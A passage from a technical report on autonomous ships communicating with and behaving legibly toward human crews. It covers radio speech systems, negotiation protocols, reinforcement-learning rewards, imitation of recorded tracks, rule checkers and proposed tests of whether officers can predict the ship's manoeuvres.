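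In tests in Korean, the system misheard 8.2% of words and produced a suitable reply in 96.3% of cases. It took 0.4 seconds to transcribe a ten-second message and about four seconds to find a scenario, so computing time would be a minor source of delay. The researchers simulated radio noise by filtering microphone recordings and adding white noise. They report a high error rate for replies outside the prepared scenarios.

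With an 8.2% error rate, about two in three twelve-word messages would contain at least one error if errors fell evenly across words, but they were concentrated in proper nouns, such as the names of piers and destinations. If ships' names prove equally difficult, the system will be weakest at working out who is calling whom, which also went wrong in the 2006 collision. It could reduce that risk by checking each name against nearby AIS signals and asking the caller to confirm their position.

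The British company Marine AI launched a government-backed project in August 2025 to let uncrewed vessels talk to other ships in natural language, according to SWZ Maritime's *UK trials voice for uncrewed vessels* (2025). RINA's *Marine AI looks to give uncrewed vessels a voice* describes a planned sea trial in which an uncrewed boat off Plymouth and Portsmouth would talk to the Royal Navy's test ship *Patrick Blackett* and its large uncrewed submarine *Excalibur*. Both announcements came before the trial had produced results. Naval crews who are expecting the experiment will also be easier to talk to than a fishing skipper who is surprised by the call.

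Other researchers use language models to choose a ship's manoeuvres. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) describes a model that recommends avoiding action to its own ship's navigators, and *Large language model based decision making for COLREGs* describes one that makes high-level decisions for an autonomous vessel. A language model can describe one manoeuvre and select another, so using the same model to decide and to talk would not guarantee the connection missing from the NTNU prototype. Its replies would still have to be checked against the commands that reach the rudder and engine.

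### Bargaining over the size of a turn

*A negotiation method for cooperative collision avoidance between ships* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces free conversation with short coded messages. The autonomous ship starts a negotiation when another ship is within six nautical miles, their plans conflict and they are on course to pass less than a mile apart. In the main test, the two ships negotiate how far the give-way ship should turn.

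The method is based on the work of the economist Frederik Zeuthen. Each side makes an offer, and the software then estimates how much each would lose by accepting the other's. Let *U* be how satisfactory a turn is to one side, from 0 to 1, with 0 for a failed negotiation. That side's tolerance for risking failure is

(*U*(own offer) − *U*(other's offer)) / *U*(own offer).

The side with the lower figure has less to lose by conceding, so it should concede next. The autonomous ship calculates its own *U* from the remaining collision risk. It can't know the crew's *U*, so it assumes that the crew are fully satisfied with their own opening offer and 60% satisfied with the largest turn they would accept. The ship estimates that largest turn with Bayes' rule, starting from AIS records and captains' opinions and updating after each reply.

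In the main test case, a crewed ship should give way to the autonomous ship but hasn't. The autonomous ship first suggests that the crew turn 40.6° to starboard, and the crew offers 30°. The software then raises its estimate of the crew's limit from 35.1° to 40.8°, on the assumption that people usually open with less than they would accept. The autonomous ship closes a third of the gap by suggesting 37°, and the crew offers 33°. The autonomous ship then closes half of the new gap by suggesting 35°, which the crew accepts. Negotiation stops after three rounds at most, and the autonomous ship accepts earlier if the gap falls to 20% of its original size.

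The formula determines only who concedes, since the size of each concession is fixed in advance. The worked figures also appear to mix up the two sides' values, because the 0.6078 used for the autonomous ship's satisfaction with the crew's offer is exactly what the crew's estimated function gives for the autonomous ship's offer. If the values are swapped, the crew should have conceded first. The ships would still have been safe, because every turn on offer kept them more than a mile apart.

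Delay is a bigger problem. The exchange takes 12 messages, six of them from the crew. The ships start 3.14 miles apart and will be closest in just over nine minutes. The figures below are based on the ships' published positions, courses and speeds, with each turn treated as instantaneous.

| What the crewed ship does | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 miles |
| Turns 30° at once | 1.26 miles |
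| Turns 35° at once | 1.35 miles |
| Turns 35° after three minutes of messages | 1.16 miles |

If the crew takes 30 seconds over each message, the ships end up closer together than if it had made its first suggested turn. Negotiating the extra five degrees is worthwhile only if the exchange takes less than about a minute and a half in total. Most of the benefit comes from getting the crew to act at all, and one radio call or five short blasts might have done that.

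The model's main assumption is that the crew will answer messages. A licensed captain on the research team played the crew and answered every one. But a give-way ship may have failed to act because its officer is asleep, busy or looking elsewhere, and that officer is unlikely to answer a coded request to bargain. Crews would also need new displays and training to take part.

Two more test cases show how negotiation can help and how it can do harm. In one, the stand-on ship unexpectedly turned to port when the ships were 8.7 miles apart. After its crew explained the turn, the autonomous ship increased its turn from 23.5° to 53.5°, which gave it a safe passing distance. The ships exchanged information with plenty of time to spare, and this is the most convincing of the three cases.

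In the other, the ships met head-on. The autonomous ship was going to turn 26° to starboard, and its plan assumed that the crewed ship would turn too. The crew refused to turn and asked the autonomous ship to turn 40°. They eventually agreed that the autonomous ship alone would turn, by 31°. Rule 14 of COLREG requires both ships to turn. The software was supposed to check that proposals complied with COLREG, yet it accepted the kind of agreement that the UK agency warns against.

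### Agreements that a third ship can't hear

Wang and colleagues tested only pairs of ships. Suppose ships A and B agree that A will hold its course and B will turn 30° to port to pass behind it. A third ship is overtaking B, half a mile off B's port side. Its officer expects B to hold its course, because B is the stand-on ship in the crossing with A. Instead, B turns towards the third ship.

An officer on a third ship might overhear an agreement made over VHF, but not one made in a private chat or a coded exchange. An officer who tried Hodne and Skåden's prototype raised this problem, and a traffic-service operator whom Hodne and Skåden observed valued VHF because one message reaches several ships. They propose sending automatically translated group messages to every ship inside an area marked on the chart, but their prototype handled only one-to-one chats. Small boats without the new display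 would depend on a spoken version of the messages.

An autonomous ship can avoid most of these dangers by starting a manoeuvre that COLREG already requires and then announcing it. If A has turned to starboard and broadcasts that it will pass behind B, nobody is worse off for mishearing a name or missing the message. One officer in the usability test wanted this kind of announcement without having to ask for it. Broadcasting every turn would be impractical in a crowded strait, so the software should announce only the manoeuvres that others might misread. If another ship's crew asks for something that departs from the rules, the autonomous ship can refuse or pass the request to its remote operator, and keep manoeuvring safely meanwhile.

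Speech is most useful when other crews can't tell from a ship's movement what has happened. In the earlier example, when B lost its link to shore and stopped in front of A, it could have broadcast its name and position and announced that it had stopped and would not move again without warning. A recorded message in IMO's standard phrases would be enough, and it would work without the link to shore.

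## Training a ship to behave legibly

In most of the planners described so far, engineers wrote the penalties and rules by hand. In reinforcement learning, software instead learns to steer by trial and error in a simulator. The result is a policy, usually a neural network, that turns the current situation into a steering command. A policy can cope with encounters nobody listed in advance, but it learns only what its reward measures. Published rewards for ships mostly measure progress, safety and rule compliance, and leave out whether anyone else could tell what the ship was about to do.

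### Learning to steer by trial and error

Martin Waltz and Ostap Okhrin's *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, from 2022, is a good example of the method. Their software learned to steer a simulated 320-metre tanker on a calm sea. The training had four ingredients:

- The state is the information the policy receives. It covers the tanker's own motion, its rudder angle, and the distance and direction to its destination. For each other ship it includes the speed, relative heading, distance, bearing, type of COLREG encounter and a collision-risk score from 0 to 1.
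- The actions are to move the rudder 5° to port, move it 5° to starboard or leave it alone, once every three seconds. The policy can't change the engine speed.
- The reward is a number that the simulator gives after each step.
- The encounters involve up to three other ships, most of them placed so that they would come close to the tanker after 19 to 25 minutes if it didn't steer.

For each action *a* in a state *s*, the network estimates the total reward that will follow:

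*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

Here γ is 0.999, so a reward 35 minutes ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one. After each step, the training program moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. The tanker steers at random at first, then relies more and more on the estimates. Training lasted ten million steps, or nearly a year of simulated sailing.

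### How COLREG enters the reward

| Part of the reward | Weight | What costs points |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0.325 | Pointing away from the destination |
| COLREG | 0.325 | Swinging to port when meeting a ship head-on or giving way to one from starboard |
| Collision risk | 0.293 | Being at risk from any ship, with a large penalty for a collision |
| Comfort | 0.049 | Moving the rudder when no ship's risk score is above 0.2 |
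| Distance | 0.008 | Making slow progress |

The COLREG part treats a starboard turn of 2° the same as one of 30° and does not penalize holding course. A large turn scores better only because it lowers the collision risk sooner. Because the parts are added together, a wrong turn is penalized but not forbidden. Turning to port for a minute loses about 6.5 points, while each three-second step in a collision loses about 2.9.

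Waltz and Okhrin added the comfort part to prevent unnaturally frequent course changes, but it stops applying once any ship's risk score rises above 0.2. So during an encounter, when another officer is most likely to be watching, nothing directly discourages the string of small turns that Rule 8 warns against.

*Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues, 2021) builds in the rules less directly, by penalising a collision-risk score that is higher for ships on the starboard side. The reward has no separate COLREG term. The part of the score that depends on bearing is 0.79 for a ship 60° off the starboard bow and 0.20 for one 60° off the port bow. Another part penalises crossing ahead. The policy therefore learned to turn to starboard in head-on meetings and to pass behind crossing ships. The paper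 leaves out Rule 8 because it was too hard to quantify.

It behaved correctly in all 100 runs of each of three simple encounters. But the researchers point out that the sharp manoeuvres COLREG requires for clear communication are often not the most efficient, or even the least risky. A reward based only on risk and progress does not encourage these manoeuvres.

### Target ships that never react

In both training simulators, the other ships sail in straight lines whatever the learning ship does. Larsen and colleagues also tested their policy among recorded tracks from the Trondheimsfjord, but recorded ships can't react either.

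An unclear manoeuvre can look harmless in training. In the crossing of A and B, a late turn by A works as long as B holds its course, but a real officer on B might lose patience and turn to port, cancelling the effect of A's turn. A policy that never meets such an officer in training has little reason to turn earlier.

The simulation also misrepresents the stand-on role. A ship crossing from port should give way, but the simulated one never does. If the learning ship held its course, as Rule 17 first requires, it would usually come dangerously close to the other ship. Training therefore rewards it for maneuvering, but a real give-way ship may turn at the same time. Waltz and Okhrin acknowledge that their work focuses on cases where the learning ship must give way.

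More recent work addresses other weaknesses. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* searches for encounters in which the policy breaks a formal rule and uses them in training, which should expose failures that random encounters miss. *Sim2Sea* (2026) is about transferring a learned policy from simulation to a real vessel in congested waters. However, a policy that follows every formal rule and works well at sea could still turn the ship too late for a nearby crew to understand its intentions.

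### Rewarding an observer's correct belief

Developers could train for legibility in at least five ways, some of which researchers have tried mainly outside shipping.

| Method | What it adds to training | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Observer reward | Points when a model observer infers the right intention | Robot arms and animated dots, using planners |
| Reacting partners | Other ships that respond to what they see | Ships against copies of the same policy, and varied partners mainly in games |
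| Imitation | Recorded human tracks | Ships, in simulation |
| Human ratings | People's judgements of manoeuvres | Simulated robots and language models, while ship studies have only collected ratings |
| Rule constraints | Limits on what the policy may do | Ships, mostly in simulation |

The observer reward is the most direct method. The policy learns to maximise

*J* = E[Σ (*r*(*t*) + λ · *f*(*t*) · P(true intention | movement up to *t*))]

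where *r* is the ordinary task reward, *f* gives more weight to early belief and λ sets how much legibility is worth. The probability comes from an observer model, such as the formula of Dragan and colleagues.

The formula needs a "true intention", which a policy like the tanker's doesn't have because it only picks the next rudder movement. Developers could have the software first choose a manoeuvre, such as passing behind B, and then train the policy to carry it out clearly. They could instead label the intention afterwards from what the ship did, but the ship would have no intention to share by radio or route exchange during the encounter.

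The crossing of A and B shows what a ship gives up to be legible. The officer on B starts from equal odds and judges A's turn as in the earlier worked example. Suppose A turns at the start, keeps its new course for 20 minutes and returns to its original track at the same angle.

| A's turn | Belief, clear view | Belief, poor view | CPA | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8° | 48% | 11% | 0.4 miles | 0.1 miles |
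| 12° | 99% | 47% | 0.6 miles | 0.2 miles |
| 20° | Over 99% | 99% | 1.0 mile | 0.5 miles |
| 30° | Over 99% | Over 99% | 1.5 miles | 1.1 miles |
| 60° | Over 99% | Over 99% | 2.8 miles | 4.0 miles |

This example ignores passing distance to isolate the effect of λ, the weight on legibility. Each extra mile subtracts one point, and full certainty adds λ points. With a clear view, the best turn is about 11° when λ is 1 and 14° when λ is 100. The difference is small because the model observer is already nearly certain. With a poor view, the best turns are about 17° and 24°, so in this example the assumption about what the officer can see affects the turn more than λ does.

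A policy can therefore exploit a wrong observer model without anyone intending it to. If developers assume a clear view and set λ to 1, the policy makes an 11° turn and earns almost the full bonus, but an officer with a poor view is only 35% sure that the ship is giving way. Because the two-candidate model wrongly classifies a large turn to port as giving way, a policy trained on it could learn to turn to port whenever that route is shorter.

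When the observer is hard to convince, a higher λ makes the ship's route longer and slower. At 12 knots, a 30° turn adds about five minutes and a 60° turn adds 20. A higher λ can also reduce safety, because the extra weight on early belief may make the ship turn before the other officer sees any risk of collision, and a wide turn may take it towards a third ship. If the ship earns the bonus at every step, it could increase its total reward by prolonging the encounter. Dividing the bonus by the length of the encounter, as Dragan and colleagues' score does, would remove that incentive.

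It would be safer to set a minimum passing distance and a maximum detour first, then maximise legibility within those limits. Developers could also train the policy with many observer models, including some with a poor view of the ship and some that allow for a malfunction. They should keep a few observer models out of training to test whether the policy has learned to be clear or only to satisfy the formulas used in training.

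### Partners that react, and habits only machines share

A simulated partner could contain the observer model. For example, B could hold its course as long as the model estimates that A is probably giving way, and turn if the estimate is still uncertain ten minutes before the predicted collision. An unclear manoeuvre by A would often lead to a second, more difficult encounter. A would learn to manoeuvre clearly even with λ at zero, because unclear manoeuvres would make its own route longer and less safe.

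The partners would have to vary, with some noticing A late, some following local custom and some never responding. This variety would reduce but not solve the problem of unmodelled behaviour that Rødseth and colleagues describe.

A copy of the policy is the easiest reacting partner to build, but also the least like a human crew. After training, Waltz and Okhrin placed four and then eight tankers in a circle, all heading for the centre and all using the same policy. Every tanker turned right and then left, and none collided. With eight ships, the tracks were nearly circular, as if the ships had joined a roundabout. This was impressive because the policy had trained with at most three other ships, all moving in straight lines. But if one of the eight ships had been crewed, its officer would not have known to expect this pattern, and might have seen seven ships turning for no obvious reason.

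Training copies of a ship's control system together could lead them to develop signals that human officers don't understand. For example, they might learn that a brief swing of the bow means "I will pass behind you", and come to rely on it because it always works in the simulator. If the observer model were trained alongside them, it would learn the signal too, and the legibility score would be high even though no officer knows the signal. Fitting the observer model to human judgements first and then keeping it fixed would help prevent this.

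### Learning from recorded tracks

A ship trained to imitate human crews avoids habits that only a machine would have. The most developed example of this approach for mixed traffic is a research programme at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). In the doctoral thesis *Human-MASS Interaction in Decision-Making for Safety and Efficiency*, Song (2025) argues that crews will understand an autonomous ship better if it follows human "navigational preferences". Song uses this term for patterns in recorded tracks and did not ask the officers what they preferred.

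Song took two weeks of AIS data from the Rotterdam port area in October 2023 and extracted 1,587 pairs of tracks in which two ships came near each other. A neural network compressed each pair's speeds, turns, accelerations and relative positions into a short list of numbers. A clustering program then sorted the pairs into four groups:

- ships that kept a low speed and a steady course
- ships that sped up and changed course to get through the encounter quickly
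- ships that made slow, gradual adjustments
- ships that sped up and turned sharply near the closest point

A second network uses five minutes of movement to predict which pattern applies and where both ships will go next. It identified the correct pattern in 85% of validation cases. For predictions 20 minutes ahead, it explained 85% of the variation in the ships' positions, compared with 71% to 75% for four simpler models. At ten minutes, one of the simpler models was slightly better than the network.

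The autonomous ship then plans to follow the track that the network predicts a human crew would take in its position. Song tested this by simulating a one-metre model tug as the stand-on vessel in a crossing from the recorded data. The tug followed the planned path closely.

Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Enhancing collision avoidance in mixed waterborne transport* that the approach makes crews of conventional ships less likely to misinterpret an autonomous ship's track. This is plausible, since familiar movements should be easier to predict. But their evidence covers prediction accuracy and path tracking, which don't show what an officer on another ship would understand.

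Some of the four patterns may not be responses to other ships. Song describes the sharp late turns as attempts to avoid imminent collisions, yet the average predicted passing distance in that group was about 2.8 nautical miles. Most officers would see no need to act at that distance. Ships near a port speed up and turn for many other reasons, such as leaving a channel, and AIS doesn't record why. Using four groups was also a compromise, since one of the three statistical measures gave its best result with two. Song has published the material in *Data and code underlying chapters 3-5 of the PhD thesis*, so other researchers could repeat the analysis with only closer encounters.

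Even if the patterns are real, two of them are poor models for an autonomous ship. Speeding through an encounter leaves less time to correct a mistake, and a late turn gives the other crew little warning. The data can make such habits look safer than they are, because most risky manoeuvres don't end in a collision. The many COLREG violations in the collision analysis that Zhang and colleagues cite are another reason not to copy crews indiscriminately. Developers could remove tracks in which ships break the rules or manoeuvre too late, but they would then be defining good seamanship themselves instead of learning it from the crews, as imitation was meant to allow.

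Imitation can also leave a ship's intentions unclear early on. A ship that behaves like an average crew is predictable, but its first movements may fit several patterns. For the first ten minutes, a cautious ship and one about to make a late turn can look identical. Larsen and colleagues considered training their policy to copy AIS tracks but decided against it, partly because evidence from self-driving cars suggested that such policies cope poorly with unfamiliar situations.

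### Learning from people's ratings

Ratings could teach a policy which human habits are worth copying. In a common method, people watch two manoeuvres and choose the better one. A program then fits a score *R* so that

P(people prefer 1 to 2) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

and the policy trains with *R* as part of its reward. The TU Delft group has collected ratings of ship manoeuvres, though it used them to model trust and not to train a policy. Its earlier review of 105 studies, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions*, had found little research connecting trust with safety and efficiency.

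In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025), 26 seafarers watched a simulated bulk carrier meet a container ship approaching from starboard. The researchers told them that the bulk carrier was autonomous, but an experienced operator was steering it to a script. Depending on the run, it turned to starboard early, at the usual time or at the last moment, or to port at the usual time. After each run, the participants rated their trust at five stages on a scale of 1 to 7.

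Average trust at each stage was between 3.6 and 3.9. It fell when the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, then partly recovered. Participants trusted the ship more when it turned to starboard, as the rules suggest, than when it turned to port (p < 0.001). They also seemed to trust it less when it turned early or at the last moment than when it turned at the usual time, but the paper reports a significant difference only for direction.

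The group then built a Bayesian network, a model of how some factors change the probability of others, to predict trust from the manoeuvre and the person's background. It predicts a 33% chance of low trust during a turn to port. The chance of high trust is greatest, at 28%, for a starboard turn at the usual time.

A developer could use this model as a reward, but it would provide a weak training signal. It describes a manoeuvre only by its direction and by whether it was early, standard or late, so a starboard turn of 12° would score the same as one of 30°. A policy trained to please the average rater might also suit few real officers, because the ship's behaviour, the stage and the participants' backgrounds together explained 34% of the variation in trust, while adding differences between individuals raised this to 77%.

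The participants also rated the encounter as supervisors of the autonomous ship, not as officers on the container ship, and they did so after seeing how it ended. A late turn can earn a good rating because the raters already know it worked. To train for legibility, developers would need ratings from people who watch from the other ship and see only the beginning of a manoeuvre.

### Rules around a learned policy

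A hard constraint can make it impossible for the policy to break a rule, rather than just penalizing violations in the reward. At each step, a checking program removes the actions that would break a rule, and the policy chooses from the rest. If A had to give way to B, for example, the checker could rule out turns to port and starboard turns of less than 30°. The policy then couldn't choose a smaller turn, however heavily the reward weighted fuel or time.

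The checker is only as good as its rules, and sometimes no action satisfies all of them. In the earlier three-ship crossing, for example, the checker would reject every action available to the policy unless it had a ranking of the rules, like the one in the posetal planner.

Song's thesis combines learned predictions with written rules, but without a strict constraint of this kind. It translates Rules 13 to 18 into if-then statements that assign each ship a role and an action. Under one of these, the autonomous stand-on ship should turn to starboard if the give-way ship keeps its course and speed, a case that straight-line training handles badly. In the planner, COLREG is an adjustable weight, which in simulation improved compliance and passing distances but made routes longer.

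In the tug simulation, this planner took over from the learned path when the predicted passing distance fell below 10 metres and the closest point was less than 50 seconds away. For a full-size tug, these limits correspond to about 300 metres and four and a half minutes. The ship follows a path meant to look familiar to other crews until the planner takes over, and may then suddenly leave that path when they have the least time to work out why. A planner that took over earlier would interrupt the learned behaviour more often but give other crews more time to respond.

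## Testing whether human navigators can anticipate the ship

Training can make a ship's intentions clear to its developers' model of an observer, but real officers may see and infer something else. A test of the finished ship can measure whether it avoided a collision, whether it obeyed COLREG, or whether people on the other ship predicted what it would do. A ship can do well on the first two measures and still surprise the people on the other ship.

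In the crossing of A and B, A must give way, and the ships will collide in 20 minutes if neither acts. Suppose A is autonomous and immediately slows from 12 knots to 6. The ships pass 1.8 miles apart, and COLREG allows a ship to give way by slowing, so A has been safe and compliant. But a change of speed is hard to see from another ship, so B's officer may spend several minutes preparing to act alone, which a recording of the two tracks would not show.

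### Scoring a ship's track

Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, published algorithms that score recorded tracks from 0 to 100%, with one score for safety and others for compliance with the steering rules. They wanted a "road test" for autonomous vessels to take before operating among crewed ones. The algorithms score the tracks from the viewpoint of a neutral observer ashore who knows every ship's exact position. The safety score depends on CPA and can also account for the ships' headings at that moment, because crossing close ahead of a ship is more dangerous than passing the same distance behind it.

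A give-way ship loses compliance points if it acts late:

deduction = *D* · (*r*₁ − *r*₂) / *r*₁

Here *r*₁ is the distance at which it detected the other ship, *r*₂ is the distance at which it manoeuvred, and *D* is a maximum that the evaluator chooses. It also loses points for a turn of θ degrees that is smaller than 30°:

deduction = 50% · (30 − θ) / 30

The 30° comes from common practice, though Woerner and colleagues note that case law has set the minimum at 35°. A similar formula deducts up to 50% if the ship reduces its speed by less than half. By default, the program applies the turn and speed deductions only if both are at least 30%. The table shows the results for A, with *D* set to 50% and detection at 5.7 miles.

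| What A does | CPA | Score for acting early | Score for acting clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns 30° to starboard at once | 1.5 miles | 100% | 100% |
| Turns 30° to starboard after ten minutes | 0.7 miles | 75% | 100% |
| Turns 10° to starboard at once | 0.5 miles | 100% | 33% |
| Turns 13° to starboard at once | 0.6 miles | 100% | 100% |
| Turns 5° every two minutes, six times | 1.1 miles | 100% | 100% |
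| Slows to 6 knots at once | 1.8 miles | 100% | 100% |

The closer passes would get lower safety scores, but the clarity scores have their own problems. Turning three degrees further raises the clarity score from 33% to 100%, although in the earlier worked example an officer with a poor view would be only about 60% sure that a ship turning 13° was giving way. Six small turns also score 100% if the evaluator measures the total change of course. Woerner and colleagues say that evaluators should penalise such a series, but the formula for the size of a turn includes no penalty for it. Slowing to half speed also scores 100%, although it is the hardest of these actions to see.

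The formula for late action also gives a ship with better sensors a lower score for the same turn. If A detects B at 11.4 miles and turns at 5.7, it loses 25%. If it first detects B at 5.7 miles and makes the same turn, it loses nothing, though B's officer can't tell the difference. A developer who wanted a high score would make the ship turn as soon as it detected anything, which is the premature turn that Porathe warns against.

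For a stand-on ship, the program deducts up to 50% for a change of course. The deduction starts at 2° and reaches its maximum at 30°. The evaluator has to exempt a ship that turned because the other failed to give way, so must decide when that failure became clear. The exemption matters because courts have repeatedly assigned stand-on ships part of the blame, usually 25%, for keeping their course and speed until they collided.

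Evaluators can change nearly all of these settings, and better ones would remove some of the oddities. For example, the program could count only the largest single turn. A computer can score thousands of runs overnight, so these scores are a quick way to reject bad software. But converting degrees of turn to a percentage relies on a guess about what other officers notice, and evaluators have to check that guess against their actual judgements.

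Scoring is also harder when more than two ships meet. In *Quantifying Good Seamanship For Autonomous Surface Vessel Performance Evaluation*, Stankiewicz, Heistand and Kobilarov argue that strictly measuring compliance is then less useful, because the rules can conflict and judging compliance becomes extremely subjective. They instead propose measures of "good seamanship" that apply to any number of ships.

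### Rules written as conditions over time

Temporal logic is a notation for conditions that must hold at particular times, and a computer can check a track against them automatically. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, use it to write out the rules for two power-driven ships. With the names simplified, their rule for the give-way ship in a crossing is

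G(crossing persists ⇒ F[0, *r*+*m*](manoeuvre) ∧ F[*r*, *r*+2*m*](no collision course))

G means "at all times", F means "at some moment in this interval", ⇒ means "implies" and ∧ means "and". The reaction time *r* is how long an officer would need to decide that the crossing will persist, and *m* is the time allowed for manoeuvring.

Suppose *r* is one minute, *m* is three minutes, and the evaluator counts only a starboard turn of at least 30° as a manoeuvre. Once the rule applies, A has four minutes to complete the turn, and it must be off the collision course at some moment between minutes one and seven. If A turns 5° every two minutes, it fails because it has turned only 15° by the deadline. It also fails if it waits ten minutes to turn. The formula detects both failures because it includes deadlines, which a measure of total course change lacks.

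Ship A also breaks the rule if it slows down instead of turning, although COLREG permits this. Krasowski and Althoff require every give-way ship to make a large change of heading so that others can recognise the manoeuvre. Their formula is therefore stricter than the law on this point and probably closer to what B's officer needs. The stand-on rule uses a third operator, U ("until"), to specify that the ship must not turn until it is no longer the stand-on ship. An emergency rule overrides the other rules when another vessel could soon reach the ship's path.

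In simulation, a learned controller restricted to actions that passed these checks obeyed every formalised rule and never collided. The guarantee covers only two ships in open water and assumes the other ship's position is known exactly. It doesn't cover the emergency manoeuvre, because COLREG doesn't define what minimising the risk would mean.

A check can also run live on board, when the other ship's next movements are uncertain. *Staying on Spec* describes a monitor that considers all positions the other ship is likely to reach in the next 2.5 seconds and calculates the best and worst cases for each condition. If any likely movement would create a lasting encounter, the ship turns about 46° to starboard. The researchers tested the monitor in a laboratory pool with a one-metre model tug and a 2.6-metre model drillship. They compared it with two other monitors, one that predicted a single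 path and one based on time to closest point of approach (TCPA).

In head-on encounters with waves, the tug collided in three of eight runs with the single-path monitor, one of ten with the TCPA monitor and none of eight with the new monitor, which had no collisions in its 40 encounters overall. The paper says that the new monitor consistently detected encounters earlier than both alternatives, but its averages show the TCPA monitor acting sooner in three of the four sets of runs. The TCPA monitor's main weakness was that it sometimes triggered too soon and sometimes too late. Nobody was navigating the drillship, so the experiment measured whether the tug acted at the right time, not whether anyone could tell what it was doing.

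Larger simulations have the same gap. *JaxNaviSim* (2026) replays recorded traffic, which can't react to the ships under test. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* ran 4,049 critical scenarios with simulated ships that do react, following the rules. It notes that there is no standard for simulating interactive traffic. A simulated ship that works from exact data and always applies the rules won't misread a small turn, so testing against it can't show which turns human navigators would misread.

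### Asking people what the ship will do next

In a frozen-scene test, an officer watches an encounter in a bridge simulator until the researchers pause it and hide the displays. The officer then predicts what the other ship will do in the next few minutes, choosing from a list such as hold course, turn to starboard, turn to port or slow down, and says how sure they are. The researchers repeat this at several points to find the time to a correct prediction, which is when the officer's answers become right and stay right. The useful measure is how far this time precedes the officer's own decision. If B's officer would act alone ten minutes before the collision, a correct prediction nine minutes before it is too late.

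Confidence needs its own score, because a confident mistake is more dangerous than an honest doubt. A common choice is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the officer gave to an event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. An officer who is 90% sure that A will turn scores 0.01 if it turns and 0.81 if it doesn't. One who is 50% sure scores 0.25 either way. Lower is better.

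An officer can answer correctly just by knowing the rules. In an ordinary crossing, one who always answers "it will turn to starboard" will usually be right without looking at the ship. The test therefore needs scenes in which the ship does something else for a good reason, and a comparison group who see only the starting positions. The difference between the groups' scores measures how much seeing the ship move helped people anticipate it.

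Freezing the scene also changes how people behave, since an officer who expects a question watches more closely than one who is also checking a chart and answering the radio. Free-running tests avoid this. The officer steers one ship, software steers the other, and the researchers record what both do. A good measure is needless evasive action, such as a stand-on officer turning away when the autonomous ship is already giving way. The closest point of approach (CPA) is harder to interpret, because passing at three miles looks very safe even if the officer turned away early out of confusion about the other ship.

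In blind expert ratings, experienced navigators judge manoeuvres without knowing whether a person or software chose them, which guards against prejudice for or against software. As with ratings used for training, the raters should see only the opening minutes of each manoeuvre.

### How close existing experiments come

None of the experiments described earlier asked navigators on one ship to predict the next manoeuvre of an actual autonomous controller on another. *MASS, COLREG, and technologies* reports a study that adapted bridge simulators to test autonomous navigation and had maritime simulation lecturers assess the performance against set criteria. The main difficulty was that COLREG is subjective and seafarers avoid collisions differently in the same situation. A test that relies on one expert's idea of a good manoeuvre could therefore be misleading. The table compares this study with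 others that come close to testing whether navigators can predict an autonomous ship's manoeuvres.

| Experiment | Who took part | What they faced | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MASS, COLREG, and technologies* | Simulation lecturers | A collision-avoidance algorithm | Predictions from another bridge |
| *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* | Four experienced mariners | A collision-avoidance system they monitored | The view from another ship |
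| Song and colleagues | 26 seafarers | A person steering to a script | Autonomous control and the view from another ship |
| Baldvinsson | Seven navigators | A ship that broke the rules | Autonomous control, except as a hypothetical |
| Wang and colleagues | One captain from the research team | Negotiating software | Independent participants and predictions |

The last experiment did put a person opposite working software, but the software sent messages explaining its actions. The evidence on whether officers can anticipate autonomous ships is therefore mostly indirect. It comes from encounters involving odd manoeuvres, labels, shared routes and scripts.

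### A test built from these parts

The design below is a synthesis of these methods, not an existing standard, and its thresholds are illustrative.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Ships to watch | The autonomous ship's final software, experienced officers steering the same simulated ship, and a deliberately unclear controller |
| Observers | Merchant officers, crews of ferries and fishing boats, and small-boat users |
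| Encounters | Crossings as give-way and as stand-on ship, head-on meetings, near-overtaking, three ships, a stop after a lost link, and runs with no reason to turn |
| Task | Half the observers predict from frozen scenes, and half steer freely |
| Pass criterion | For every group of observers, the 95% interval for correct predictions lies above 85%, the score is at most five points below that for the officers' ship, and there are no serious misreadings |

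A misreading counts as serious in this test if the observer makes a manoeuvre that cancels the autonomous ship's, as when both ships turn and end up back on a collision course. Observers shouldn't know who or what is steering. A separate run with the autonomous ship labelled could then show whether a purple light or an "A" on the screen changes their predictions.

The officers' ship provides a fair standard because people misread human officers too. If observers predict only 80% of the officers' manoeuvres in a three-ship encounter, a fixed threshold of 95% is too high for an autonomous ship in that encounter. The unclear controller shows whether the test can detect unclear behaviour. It could turn 5° every two minutes, which earns full marks in the scoring table above. If observers predict it as well as they predict the others, the scenes are too easy or the questions too crude, and passing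 the test is weak evidence that a ship's intentions are clear.

Small-boat users should see only what they would see from a low seat in moving water, without radar, AIS or a chart. Simulated scenes can supply much of this. *Aeolus Ocean* (Vekinis and Perantonis, 2023) describes a simulated sea with adjustable waves, weather and time of day, built to train a controller that recognises ships by camera. Similar scenes could show people the ship at dusk or in rain. Averaging results across all observers would be a mistake, because a ship that merchant officers understand easily could pass on average even if most kayakers had no idea what it was doing.

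Developers should not see the exact encounters beforehand, for the same reason that they should keep some observer models out of training.

### What 300 clean encounters can show

Suppose observers steer through 300 encounters without a serious misreading. If the true rate of such misreadings is *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. So at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about one in a hundred.

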